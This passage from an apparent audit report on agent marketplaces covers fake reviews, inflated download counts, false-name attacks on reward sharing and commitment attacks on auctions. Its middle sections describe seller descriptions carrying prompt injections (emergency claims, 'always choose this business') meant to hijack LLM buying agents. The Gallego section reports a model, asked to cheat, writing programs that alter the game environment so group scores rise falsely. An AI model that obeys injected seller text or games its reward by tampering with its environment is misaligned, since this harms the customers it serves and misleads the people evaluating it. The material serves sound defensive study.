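*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) looked for bad-mouthing by comparing reviews of the same hotels on two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked there. This made a false review much cheaper to post on TripAdvisor. Real differences in quality should affect a hotel's reviews on both sites, so a gap between the sites that appears only where someone has a motive to cheat suggests manipulation.

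Hotels with a close neighbour had more bad reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, than isolated hotels did. The gap was larger when the neighbour was an independent hotel with a small owner. A large chain has more to lose if it is caught posting fake reviews, because the scandal would hurt all its hotels. Mayzlin and colleagues estimated that an independent neighbour with a small owner added about six bad reviews for a typical hotel with 120 reviews. They estimated that these independent hotels also had about seven extra good reviews of their own.

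Although those numbers are similar, the negative reviews change a hotel's average more. If a hotel has 120 reviews averaging 4 out of 5, six one-star reviews lower the average by 0.14, while seven five-star reviews raise it by less than 0.06. The method cannot show which reviews were false or which hotel wrote them. An auditor can still use it, without a fraud detector, wherever the same agents collect ratings on two platforms with different rules.

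### Enforcement in 2026

Fake reviews remain common although platforms ban them. *Five Stars Only*, a report by Osborne (2026) for the campaign group Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes brokers who recruit reviewers on Facebook and specialised websites that coordinate people or bots. Osborne notes that honest sellers, who have no remedy when competitors buy reviews, are tempted to buy them too.

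The reputation system itself creates a social dilemma for sellers. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 when neither buys reviews. Buying reviews costs 2 and takes 4 in sales from a rival that does not buy them. If only one seller buys reviews, it earns 12 and its rival earns 6. If both do, the effects on sales cancel out and each earns 8. Each seller therefore earns more by buying reviews, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if neither did.

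Governments have begun to act against platforms as well as sellers. A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans buying and selling fake reviews, including AI-written ones. British law has banned fake reviews since April 2025, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Osborne reports that the authority has opened several investigations into some of the largest companies. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but has made no finding against the company.

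The Canadian inquiry raises a concern for any audit that an operator taking a commission on sales may earn more when false ratings increase them. In the $25 example, Amazon receives $3.75 even when the sale exists only to produce a review. The law also has limited reach, because many of the people involved are outside Canada, as Osborne points out, and investigators may not know which country to start in when an agent is anonymous.

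### Faked download counts

Programmers often judge a package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, by its download count, a reputation signal that contains no one's opinion. *Reputation Radar #12* (2026), a newsletter from the security company Reput.io, describes an operation that the software-security company JFrog tracked for six months. Attackers published two dozen packages disguised as mathematics and finance libraries, then set up throwaway code projects that repeatedly installed them. The packages showed more than 370 million downloads, an average of about 15 million each, and almost none came from real users. The attackers stole about a quarter of a million euros in cryptocurrency.

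One package from the same batch also avoided the usual safety check. Many scanners watch what a package does while it installs, so the attackers made the malicious code run only when a program used the library.

Defenders' own software can also inflate download counts. *Download pumping*, a study by the security company Tenable, measured traffic to harmless packages published as a test. A package whose installation script changed with every release drew about 158 downloads per version, largely from automated scanners and other infrastructure. At that rate, an attacker could reach a million downloads by publishing about 6,300 versions, without downloading any of them. Unlike reviews, which someone has to write, download counts can be increased by any program for free, so an agent choosing software should not treat them as evidence that a package is trustworthy.

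### AI agents as buyers

Sellers have long aimed false signals at human readers, and several researchers have now tested how AI agents respond to them. For *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which LLM agents order meals or hire contractors for customers, and other LLM agents represent the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Buying agents could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

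The manipulations were passages in a business's description of itself. Some were invented awards, customers and praise, or warnings of food poisoning at other restaurants. Others were prompt injections, which are text disguised as instructions to the agent. The milder kind was an instruction to always choose that business. The stronger kind combined a declaration of an emergency with accusations of fraud or disease outbreaks at named competitors.

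Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no susceptibility to any of the attacks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, and manipulative businesses typically received fewer than one of three possible payments, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger injection. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse, and injections often redirected all their payments to the manipulator. The small models also believed the invented awards and customers. All these models are at least a year old, so the ranking matters less now than the size of the differences.

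Even the resistant models had a weakness that sellers could exploit without lying. Across the models, buyers chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. When the offers are equally good, a buyer loses nothing by taking the first, so an auditor should repeat this test with a first offer that is clearly worse. If agents still take it, a seller can profit by replying quickly and charging more. An adversary could also reply from many accounts. With seven accounts against three equally fast honest sellers, it would make the first offer 70% of the time.

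When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. An adversary that only wants to do damage might therefore fill the listings with useless businesses.

The experiment measured how sellers' claims affect buyers. It did not test how well a reputation system withstands attack, because the invented praise appeared in the seller's own text rather than in ratings collected by the marketplace. The market was also static, so agents could not learn from a bad purchase. Paying a manipulator is not always a loss, since a restaurant with a fake award may still serve the right meal at a fair price.

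*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a more recent test, in which nine models did a total of 6,156 Christmas shopping runs and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of them. Claude Opus never bought one. If every model had the same number of runs (684), the other eight bought one in about 42% of their runs on average.

A perfect score in 684 runs is strong evidence, but it does not rule out failure. If the runs were independent, a true failure rate of up to about 0.44% would still fit the result at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a seller that reached 10,000 such buyers might trap 44 of them. A real adversary could also vary the trick and succeed more often.

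Subtler signals can also influence agents. The MIT Media Lab built ABxLab, a system that sits between a website and an AI agent and alters the price, rating or wording on the page before the agent reads it. According to *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of sellers' influence on AI shoppers, experiments with ABxLab produced large and predictable shifts in what agents chose. In a Brown University thesis, Shulman found that OpenAI's Operator mostly ignored low-stock warnings, but signs of popularity could lead it to choose the more expensive of two products with the same rating.

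Commercial assistants make similar mistakes on the open web. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes tests in which the company Podqi asked assistants about roughly 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included such a site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned the shopper away. Small brands were the most likely to be replaced by a scam site, perhaps because there is less genuine material about them. The tests measured advice, so they don't show how many people would have paid these sites.

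### What the remedies cost honest sellers

Each remedy takes something from honest sellers and leaves an adversary another route.

| Remedy | What honest sellers lose | What an adversary can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Only buyers leave ratings | A way to warn others about dishonest buyers | Pose as a buyer and demand a refund under threat of a complaint |
| Only verified customers leave reviews | Reviews from customers who bought elsewhere | Refund its own reviewers, or buy a rival's cheapest product and complain |
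| The platform deletes suspicious reviews | Some genuine reviews | Sell as much as possible before the deletion |
| The platform bans sellers with fake reviews | Safety from punishment for other people's actions | Buy obviously fake praise for a rival |

The last row is a problem for Osborne's proposals, which include suspensions, lower search positions and consumer warnings. A platform needs evidence of who paid before it imposes such a penalty, and finding that evidence takes time.

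Checking reviews before they appear would prevent the early profits that sellers made on Amazon. But if a platform holds every review for 30 days, an honest seller's new product has no reviews for its first month, while established competitors keep theirs. The platform could hold only unusual bursts of praise, but a product that suddenly becomes popular for good reasons would get a similar burst.

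### When machines write and read the ratings

Leaving honest feedback takes less effort when agents do the reviewing. If one human customer in ten leaves a rating and every agent does, honest ratings increase tenfold, and an adversary needs ten times as many false ones to move an average by the same amount. But false ratings also become cheaper. The Taobao services earned 21 cents per task, while posting a rating to ERC-8004 on Base costs about 0.27 cents, or 78 times less, so the extra honest ratings do not make up for the drop in price. Automation is already visible on ERC-8004, where *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* observed reviewers moving from one agent to the next with the same scores and tags.

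Tests of agent markets often assume honest reviewers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) instructs its LLM buyers to rate each purchase honestly, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, for the benefit of other buyers. This is reasonable for studying dishonest sellers, but an auditor should also run the market with some buyers that sell their ratings and others that withhold complaints for fear of retaliation. Agents may be easier to corrupt than people in one respect, because a seller can put instructions to the reviewer in the product or in a message after the sale.

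AI buying agents also make the same mistakes at the same time. Human shoppers notice different things, so a fake award fools only some of them. If thousands of buying agents run on one model, text that works on one will probably work on most, and a seller can test the text privately on that model before publishing it. A marketplace can reduce this risk by showing agents only ratings, prices and other fixed fields, instead of text written by sellers or reviewers. However, an honest reviewer can then no longer explain that a product works well but arrives late.

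Software can also try to correct machine sellers. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tests a method that, when an LLM seller's reputation falls, adds a note to its context telling it to undo its last change to its listing. In one version, the note stays after the first fall to keep the seller from relapsing once its reputation recovers. A marketplace can do this only to sellers whose software it controls. An adversary that runs its own seller could use the same falls in reputation to learn which lies buyers notice, and keep telling the others.

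Slow enforcement also does more harm when agents buy around the clock. If false ratings bring a seller ten extra sales a day, a 100-day delay gives it 1,000 extra sales. At 1,000 extra sales a day, the same delay gives it 100,000. The marketplace can cap a seller's revenue until someone has checked its latest ratings, but the cap would also limit honest sellers whose sales suddenly rise.

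## Checking how shared rewards can be captured

Reputation helps determine which agents get the work. When several agents do a job together, another rule sets how they share the rewards, and an adversary with a spotless record can attack that rule directly. The auditor should first find out how rewards are shared. The system may divide them equally or by contribution, let agents pay one another, or rely on agents to give weight to each other's reported rewards.

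### Equal shares

Suppose four agents divide the proceeds of their work equally. Each can make a contribution that costs it 1 and adds 2 to the pot. If all four contribute, the pot is 8 and each agent earns 2 − 1 = 1. But a contribution returns only 2/4 = 0.5 to the agent that made it, so each agent earns more by not contributing. If only one agent withholds its contribution, it earns 6/4 = 1.5 and the other three earn 0.5 each.

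An adversary can take more by adding identities. If the free-rider registers as four agents, it holds four of the seven shares and collects about 3.43 of the pot of 6. Each contributor receives about 0.86, which is less than its contribution cost.

With four of the seven shares, the adversary now has a reason to work, because a contribution that costs it 1 returns 1.14. If it contributes, the pot goes back up to 8, and after costs the adversary earns 3.57 while each honest agent earns 0.14. The auditor needs to trace the payments to their owners to find the problem, because total output is the same as an honest group's.

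Rewarding only the agents that contributed would stop simple shirking. But someone then has to judge contributions, and an adversary can split one contribution among several identities so that each qualifies for a reward.

### Shares based on contribution

The Shapley value is the best-known way to reward agents for what they contribute. An agent's Shapley value is the value it adds when it joins the group, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. If agents A and B are both needed to produce a value of 1, whichever joins second adds the whole 1. Each joins second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2.

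*Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) showed how an agent can exploit this rule by using false names. Suppose B's work has two necessary parts, and B registers as two agents that each do one part. The group now appears to have three necessary members. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3, and B collects 2/3 for the same work.

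More names bring more money, but each adds less than the one before. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives the general formula. If all n members of a group are necessary and one of them uses k names, its share rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). In a group of two sharing $100, B receives $50 under one name, $66.67 under two, $75 under three, $80 under four and $83.33 under five. If each extra name costs $3, B stops at five, because a sixth would bring in only $2.38. After paying $12 for the four extra names, B has $71.33.

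Splitting is profitable here because the parts are worthless without each other. When agents can replace one another, the adversary gains by merging them instead. Suppose a job needs A and either B or C. The Shapley value gives A 2/3 of the reward and B and C 1/6 each. If B and C pose as one agent, the job appears to need both of its members, so B and C together get 1/2 instead of 1/3. An auditor should therefore test both splits and mergers.

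Yokoo and colleagues proved that no rule can reward interchangeable agents equally, distribute the full value and prevent agents from gaining by using false names. Every defence has to give up one of these properties or use information beyond the names.

### What the defences give up

The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value, does not always pay out the full value. It averages what an agent adds to every possible group of the others, counting each group equally. Two necessary agents, A and B, still get 1/2 each. If B splits into two names, each of the three names gets 1/4, so B gains nothing. But the honest A also falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 goes unpaid. An adversary that wants to hurt A can therefore do so by adding a name, without reducing its own total payment. Scaling the payments up to distribute the full value gives each name 1/3, so B gets 2/3 and splitting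 is profitable again.

Another defence is to compute a Shapley value for each skill instead of each agent, and pay that value to whoever supplies the skill. An agent's total pay then doesn't depend on how many names it uses. But an agent can gain by hiding a skill. In the job that needs A and either B or C, suppose one agent has both B and C. It earns 1/6 for each, or 1/3 in total. If it hides C, B appears indispensable and earns the agent 1/2.

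Yokoo and colleagues propose a stricter solution, the anonymity-proof core, under which agents gain nothing by using false names, colluding or hiding skills. In this example, it gives the whole reward to A. For some jobs, no division of the reward meets all its conditions.

In *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (2008), Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues found a rule that always gives an answer. It calculates Shapley values for every skill that could exist, then divides the actual proceeds in those proportions among the skills that agents declare. In the example, the proportions are 2/3 to 1/6 to 1/6, and the agent gets 1/3 for declaring both of its skills, which are worth 1/6 each. If it hides C, the remaining proportions are 4 to 1 and it gets only 0.2, so it has no reason to hide anything.

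This method makes some payments unfair. An honest agent that has only skill B also gets 0.2 when C is absent, even though the job can't be done without B. In simulations with up to 12 skills, the payments differed from ordinary Shapley values by around 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer must also know every possible skill in advance, and the proof assumes that agents cannot claim skills they lack. Both conditions are hard to meet in an open market of AI agents, where owners can keep adding new tools and dividing tasks more finely.

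Burnat and Davidson tested the use of false names in a simulated market for training data. Eight providers each supplied 60 examples to a machine-learning system, and one of them cheated. The table shows the cheater's pay as a multiple of what it would have earned honestly.

| Payment rule | Data split among three names | Duplicated data under several names |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for each name | 2.40 | 2.39 |
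| Shapley value for each name | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Shapley value for each cluster of similar data | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Shapley value for each true owner | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Clustering treats near-identical examples as one contribution, which removes the profit from copying. It does nothing against a clean split, because the separate parts don't resemble one another. When the similarity test was too loose, it merged data from unrelated honest providers, and the gain from a clean split rose to 1.84. The only rule that worked against both attacks was given the true owners of the data, so even a sophisticated payment formula depends on identity checks.

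### Promises of payment

Agents can also share rewards by paying each other directly. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, showed that agents free to offer such payments may still fail to cooperate, even when promises are binding and cost nothing to make, and everyone knows the payoffs.

The trade from the start of the report shows why. Suppose A promises to pay B 1.1 if B cooperates, and then A defects. B gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. A keeps 3.9 of the 5 that a lone defector earns, which is more than the 3 it would get if both cooperated. Total earnings fall from 6 to 5.

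B cannot prevent this with promises of its own, because a promise can only offer A more money, and A can promise to hand that money back. Each agent can secure about 3.9 by such a scheme, so neither has reason to settle for 3. The payment leaves B slightly better off than under mutual defection, so it would pass a test that checks only whether everyone gained. The auditor should also compare each agent's earnings with what it would earn under mutual cooperation.

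### Payments between learning agents

In 2020, Lupu and Precup proposed gifting, which gives a learning agent an extra action that transfers reward to another agent. Ordinary learning algorithms use this action poorly because a gift may not change the recipient's behaviour until many rounds later, when the giver no longer connects the change to the gift.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with LIO, in which each agent has a separate function that sets how much to reward the others for their actions. After the others have learned from these rewards, the agent measures how their new behaviour affects its own reward and adjusts the function accordingly. Two LIO agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In a game where one agent had to lose 1 point by pulling a lever so that another could gain 10, pairs came close to the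 best possible total of 9.

The researchers also paired one LIO agent with an ordinary learner that could receive payments but not make them. Without being told to exploit its partner, the LIO agent paid it to cooperate and defected itself, much like A in the example above. Their joint reward was about −3, between the −2 of mutual cooperation and the −4 of mutual defection in that version of the game. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from misusing the payments, and note that recipients cannot refuse them.

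An agent that rewards others for cooperating can also be exploited. In Cleanup, a game in which agents must clear waste from a river before apples will grow, one LIO agent harvested apples and rewarded the other for cleaning. At intervals during training, the researchers tested the harvester with scripted partners, including one that fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste. For much of the training, the harvester gave significantly larger rewards for real cleaning than for misses. Late in training, it began rewarding misses as well, probably because its usual partner no longer missed and it had forgotten the difference. An adversary could wait until then and collect rewards for pretending to clean. An auditor should keep using fake work to test agents that give rewards, even after those agents have learned to recognise it.

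LIO's advantage over simpler methods is also uncertain. *D3C* (2020), a paper on a rival method, reports that ordinary learners did well in the same simplified version of Cleanup in which Yang and colleagues found they failed. It also criticises LIO for needing access to every other agent's decision rule. Yang and colleagues did test a version that estimates those rules from behaviour, and it worked in the lever game but learned more slowly.

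Neither gifting nor LIO lets an agent respond to a reward it receives or penalise the sender. MATE, introduced in 2022 and described at length in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024), lets recipients do both. An agent whose situation is no worse than usual thanks its neighbours by sending each a token, which they add to the reward they learn from. If a neighbour is also doing no worse than usual, counting the token, it sends a positive token back; otherwise, it sends a negative one.

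The protocol relies on agents to report truthfully how well they are doing. Suppose an adversary in the trade always defects. It sends a token when its partner cooperates, and when its partner defects, it answers the partner's token with a negative one. If tokens are worth 1, a partner that cooperates earns 0 but learns from a reward of at least 1. A partner that defects earns 1, but the negative token lowers the reward it learns from to 0. The partner will therefore learn to cooperate with an agent that always defects, although this lowers its real earnings from 1 to 0. The adversary can do this for free if tokens are only numbers in the learner's reward. If it had to back each token with money, it would pay its victim 1 out of its gain of 5.

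However, deducting gifts from the giver's own reward can also remove the cooperation. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) compared several methods using learners designed for quantum computing. Gifting with this deduction ended in mutual defection, while the best version of MATE produced mutual cooperation more than 87% of the time. *MEDIATE* (2024), a successor to MATE that doesn't need the designer to fix the token's value in advance, reached 73% to 83%. These figures don't measure how well the methods withstand an adversary.

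In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) built agents that reciprocate through their ordinary actions instead of payments. Each agent keeps a running balance of how much each partner has helped or harmed it, and responds in kind. It measures help and harm against a baseline of what it would normally expect. Zhou and colleagues update this baseline slowly, using many past rounds, because an adversary could otherwise behave badly for a while and make bad behaviour seem normal. They report that the agents resist exploitation by more complex learners. The method requires each agent to see everyone's actions and rewards.

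### Caring about reported rewards

Some designs make an agent value other agents' rewards as well as its own. Suppose an agent in the trade adds w times its partner's earnings to its own. Against a cooperator, it values cooperating at 3 + 3w and defecting at 5, so it cooperates if w is more than 2/3. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 5w and defecting at 1 + w, so it cooperates if w is more than 1/4. An agent that cares enough to cooperate with cooperators will therefore also cooperate with a partner that always defects. Zhou and colleagues make the general point that generous preferences restrain only the agents that have them.

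False reports make the problem worse when agents try to reduce inequality. Suppose five agents each earn 10 and agree to even out their incomes. If one of them reports 0, the average reported income is 8. The four honest agents each pay the liar 2, which leaves them with 8 each and the liar with 18. The larger the group, the less each victim loses and the less likely anyone is to investigate. The auditor should compare reported incomes with payment records held by someone other than the agent being checked.

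An agent can estimate its partner's reward instead of relying on reports. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that predicts how its partner will respond to an action, then values the result as if the two had swapped places. The agent learns one policy for cooperating and another for defecting, and switches between them according to how its partner behaves. A single such agent could get ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. The method covers only two players so far, and it assumes that both want roughly the same things. An adversary that profits from its partner's losses would break that assumption.

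### Steering a group that averages its estimates

Agents can use consensus learning to try to maximise their average reward without a central server. Each agent estimates how good a plan is for the group, exchanges estimates with its neighbours and moves its own estimate towards their average. *Adversarial Attacks in Consensus-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) showed that one adversary can lead all the other agents in such a network to pursue the adversary's objective instead of their own.

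The attack works because the adversary never changes its report. Suppose four honest agents value a plan at 10, and a fifth agent always reports 0. If the honest agents average all five reports every round, their estimate falls by a fifth each time and reaches about 1.1 after ten rounds. The agents' own experience may not be enough to correct this. If each honest agent also uses its experience to correct 1% of the remaining error every round, the estimate still settles at about 0.5.

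The usual defence is to discard extreme values before averaging. Suppose the honest estimates are 8, 9, 11 and 12, which average 10, and an adversary submits a fifth. If each agent drops the highest and lowest reports, the adversary can move the result no further than 9.33 or 10.67, however extreme its lie. Two colluding adversaries would defeat this version, because only one of their reports would be dropped.

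Discarding extremes also excludes honest agents whose situation is unusual. If a plan gives four agents 10 each and takes 60 from the fifth, the group loses 20 in total, but trimming removes the −60 and one of the 10s, leaving an average of 10. An adversary that knows the rule can propose plans that put all the harm on a single agent. Before accepting trimming as a defence, the auditor should test it on honest groups in which one member bears most of the loss.

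### Raising the group's score

Designers often judge a sharing mechanism by scores for the whole group, such as total reward or equality. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs to control ten agents in the game Cleanup. Showing Gemini 3.1 Pro several group scores along with the average reward raised its programs' total reward per step from 1.79 to 2.75.

In a separate test, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to cheat, and it wrote five working attacks. Each program received the live game as an input. A safety check blocked access to files and networks but did not stop programs from changing the game. The most effective single trick made apples appear at every step, whether or not anyone had cleaned the river. When one agent used it among nine simple apple-collectors, its reward rose from 17 to 999. Total reward per step reached 5.99, more than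 twice the best result without cheating.

The other nine agents also gained, with about 555 each, so the group's scores made the cheat appear to be helping everyone. Those rewards were real within the game. In a business, the equivalent would be an agent that enters invented sales in a shared ledger, which raises everyone's recorded income without bringing in any money. Gallego found no such cheating in the ordinary runs, when nobody had asked for it. Giving each program a read-only copy of the game would block these attacks.

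An agent also gained more by cheating when the others cooperated well. Jumping straight to the apples doubled its reward from 17 to 34 among agents that never cleaned the river, but raised it from 104 to 1,000 among agents that kept the river clean. A test against uncooperative agents can therefore greatly underestimate what an adversary could take from a group that cooperates well.

An adversary can distort an equality score by using false names, without any tampering. Gallego's score is 1 when all agents earn the same and falls as the gaps between them grow. If four honest agents earn 1 each and an adversary earns 6, the score is 0.6. If the adversary spreads its 6 over six identities, all ten accounts earn 1 and the score rises to 1, although the adversary still earns 60% of the income. The score is informative only if the auditor calculates it by owner rather than by account.

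## Checking who gains from the power to commit

A commitment device binds agents to future actions, while a rule for sharing rewards determines what they earn. Contracts, the main example of a commitment device, produced more cooperation than any other mechanism in the CoopEval experiments, which included no attackers. But an agent that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. An auditor therefore needs to know who can make commitments, in what order they make them, and what an agent loses by breaking one.

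### How binding promises solve the dilemma

An unconditional promise to cooperate only lets others exploit an agent without risk. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a commitment can solve the prisoner's dilemma if it depends on what the other side does. The contract described at the start of the report works this way, because an agent pays 3 only if it defects while its partner cooperates.

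Programs can achieve the same result without a penalty. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a game in which each side submits a program instead of a move, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. If both sides submit a program that cooperates when the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, each side earns 3. A side that submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. This is called a program equilibrium. It needs no court or deposit, but each side must be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run.

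### The same power in a division of 10

Suppose two agents have 10 to divide in whole units. The proposer makes one offer. If the responder accepts, they divide the 10 as offered, and if it refuses, both get nothing. A responder that cares only about its earnings accepts 1, since the alternative is 0, so the proposer offers 1 and keeps 9.

If the responder first publishes a contract that makes it refuse anything below 9, the proposer can offer 9 and keep 1, or offer less and get nothing, so it offers 9. Refusing an offer of 8 would leave the responder with 0 instead of 8, but the threat works because the responder can no longer back out.

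The proposer can defend itself with its own contract, if that contract is in place first and can depend on the responder's contract. The proposer commits to offering 1 if the responder has not bound itself and 0 if it has. The responder would now lose 1 by binding itself, so it doesn't, and the proposer keeps 9 again.

| Who can make a binding commitment | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|
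| Nobody | 9 | 1 |
| The responder, before the offer | 1 | 9 |
| Both, with the proposer first and able to respond to the responder's contract | 9 | 1 |
| Both, each without seeing the other's contract | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the proposer has committed to offering 1 and the responder has committed to refusing any offer below 9. Either demand would have succeeded if the other agent had not committed.

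### When contracts can respond to one another

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) gave a general model of such contests in *Game theory on the blockchain*. They studied blockchain smart contracts, which anyone can read and which run without further action by their owner. They modeled a contract as a cut in the tree of possible moves, because it removes some of the owner's future options.

If one agent has a contract, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium (second row of the table). The leader commits to a plan, and the others see it and choose their best response. If a second agent also has a contract, and the first contract can depend on it, the result is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium (third row). The leader now commits to a rule for responding to each strategy the follower might adopt, so it can punish the follower for choosing the wrong one. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach note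 that going first is never a disadvantage in this model, because the leader can always deploy an empty contract.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, turned this into a test. A game is Stackelberg resilient if giving every agent a contract, in any order, leaves the equilibrium earnings unchanged. The division of 10 units fails this test because giving the responder a contract shifts 8 units to the responder.

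The prisoner's dilemma also fails the resilience test, but there commitments benefit both agents, raising each one's earnings from 1 to 3. A failed test therefore shows only that commitments matter, and the auditor still has to work out who gains. An auditor does want resilience in the escrow services and auctions around a deal, which should work as designed whatever contracts the participants bring.

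For two agents who can see each other's moves, a program can run this test quickly. It works backwards from the final outcomes and lists those the leader can force by threatening the follower with something worse. With three or more agents, the problem is intractable in general. If a search for commitment attacks in a larger market finds none, the auditor should ask how many kinds of contract it covered.

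### How buyers can conspire against an auctioneer

In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) describe an attack on auctions of identical items, which many blockchains use to sell space for transactions. In their smallest example, three buyers compete for two items. Buyer 1 values an item at 25 cents, buyer 2 at 50 and buyer 3 at 75. The two highest bidders each win an item and pay what they bid, and the auctioneer breaks ties at random. The buyers know one another's values.

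Without contracts, buyers 2 and 3 each bid just over 25 cents, enough to beat buyer 1. The auctioneer receives about 50 cents.

Now suppose buyer 3 can deploy a contract first. The attack works as follows:

1. Buyer 3's contract bids two of the smallest units of currency if both other buyers bind themselves to bid one unit. Otherwise, it makes the normal bid of just over 25 cents.
2. If the others comply, buyer 3 is certain of an item, and the other two have an even chance of getting the second, all at almost no cost.
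3. Buyer 1 complies because half a chance of an item worth 25 is better than losing the auction.
4. Buyer 2 compares a certain gain of 25 in the normal auction with half a chance of 50. The two are equal except for a fraction of the smallest unit, which tips the balance towards complying.

Buyer 1 can also lead the attack by making a more aggressive threat. Its contract bids just over 50 cents unless the others comply. Carrying out the threat would lose buyer 1 about 25 cents, since it would pay about 50 for an item it values at 25. But buyer 2 would then win nothing, and buyer 3 would have to pay over 50, so both prefer the lottery.

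| | Normal auction | Buyer 3 leads | Buyer 1 leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 0 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Buyer 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Buyer 3 | 50 | 75 | 37.5 |
| Auctioneer | 50 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Total | 125 | 112.5 | 87.5 |

The total falls because a lottery sometimes gives an item to the buyer who values it less. When buyer 1 leads, buyer 3 also loses 12.5, so the attack can hurt other buyers too.

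With more buyers, the leader can promise free items to those who would otherwise refuse. Suppose n buyers compete for m items and k buyers, including the leader, are sure of one. Each of the rest has a chance of (m − k)/(n − k) in the lottery. In the normal auction, it would have to outbid w, the highest value among the losers. A buyer with value v therefore complies if

v / w < (n − k) / (n − m)

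In the example, the right-hand side is 2, and buyer 2's ratio is 50/25, also 2. If values are evenly spaced and the leader promises items to the keenest buyers, the next keenest is always exactly at the limit. The attack is safer for the leader when values are closer together. If buyer 2 valued an item at 40, it would compare 15 in the auction with 20 in the lottery and comply. At 60, it would compare 35 with 30 and refuse. Buyers who dislike risk are also more likely to refuse.

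An auctioneer can limit the damage by setting a minimum price. With a minimum of 20 cents an item, it still receives 40 cents in the example, but it sells nothing when all the buyers value an item at less than 20 cents.

Sellers can use the same technique against a buyer. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) considers several vendors along a buyer's path, where each step reduces the purchase's value to the buyer by, say, 10%. Without contracts, the first vendor can charge only 10% of the full value, because the buyer could go to the next one. With contracts, the first vendor threatens to give the product away unless every other vendor commits to charging full value. If they do, it demands full value from the buyer as a side payment.

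The others gain nothing by either complying or refusing, so the vendor may need to add small bribes. Landis and Schwartzbach believe the attack is not feasible today, partly because most blockchains support too few kinds of instruction. A platform for AI agents that let contracts read and respond to one another would remove that obstacle.

### Who gets to commit first

These attacks depend on the order of commitments, so the auditor should find out who controls that order. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) expect agents to compete for the leader's position, for example by flooding the network so that rivals' commitments don't arrive. On blockchains, whoever orders the transactions can read the pending ones and insert their own just before or after them.

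Leadership can be valuable even without a threat. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation. In the trade, cooperation raises total earnings from 2 to 6. A proposer could keep 4.9 and leave its partner 1.1, slightly more than the 1 the partner would earn without a contract. Total earnings would still be 6, so the auditor should also compare what each side gets. Rotating the right to propose would even out the gains over time, as long as an adversary can't take extra turns under other names.

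### Which games commitments leave unchanged

A game is resilient if all agents prefer the same outcome and that outcome is already the equilibrium, because no agent can gain by making a threat. Landis and Schwartzbach also proved that a game that is resilient when a given number of agents have contracts remains resilient when fewer do. An auditor who establishes resilience with every agent able to commit therefore need not test smaller groups.

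They then compared two escrow designs that look alike. Suppose a buyer values an item at 20 and the price is 10. In one design, the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the item and deposits 5, and the buyer deposits the price plus 5. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the escrow program checks the item against the fingerprint, and the buyer loses the extra 5 if the dispute was false.

A seller can turn this penalty against an honest buyer. Its contract sends the real item only if the buyer commits to disputing the delivery anyway, and otherwise sends a worthless one. A buyer who complies pays a total of 15 for an item worth 20, a gain of 5, while one who refuses gets its money back and gains nothing. So the buyer complies and ends up 5 worse off than in an honest trade. The seller earns 10, the same as in an honest trade, so this attack appeals to an adversary that wants to do damage.

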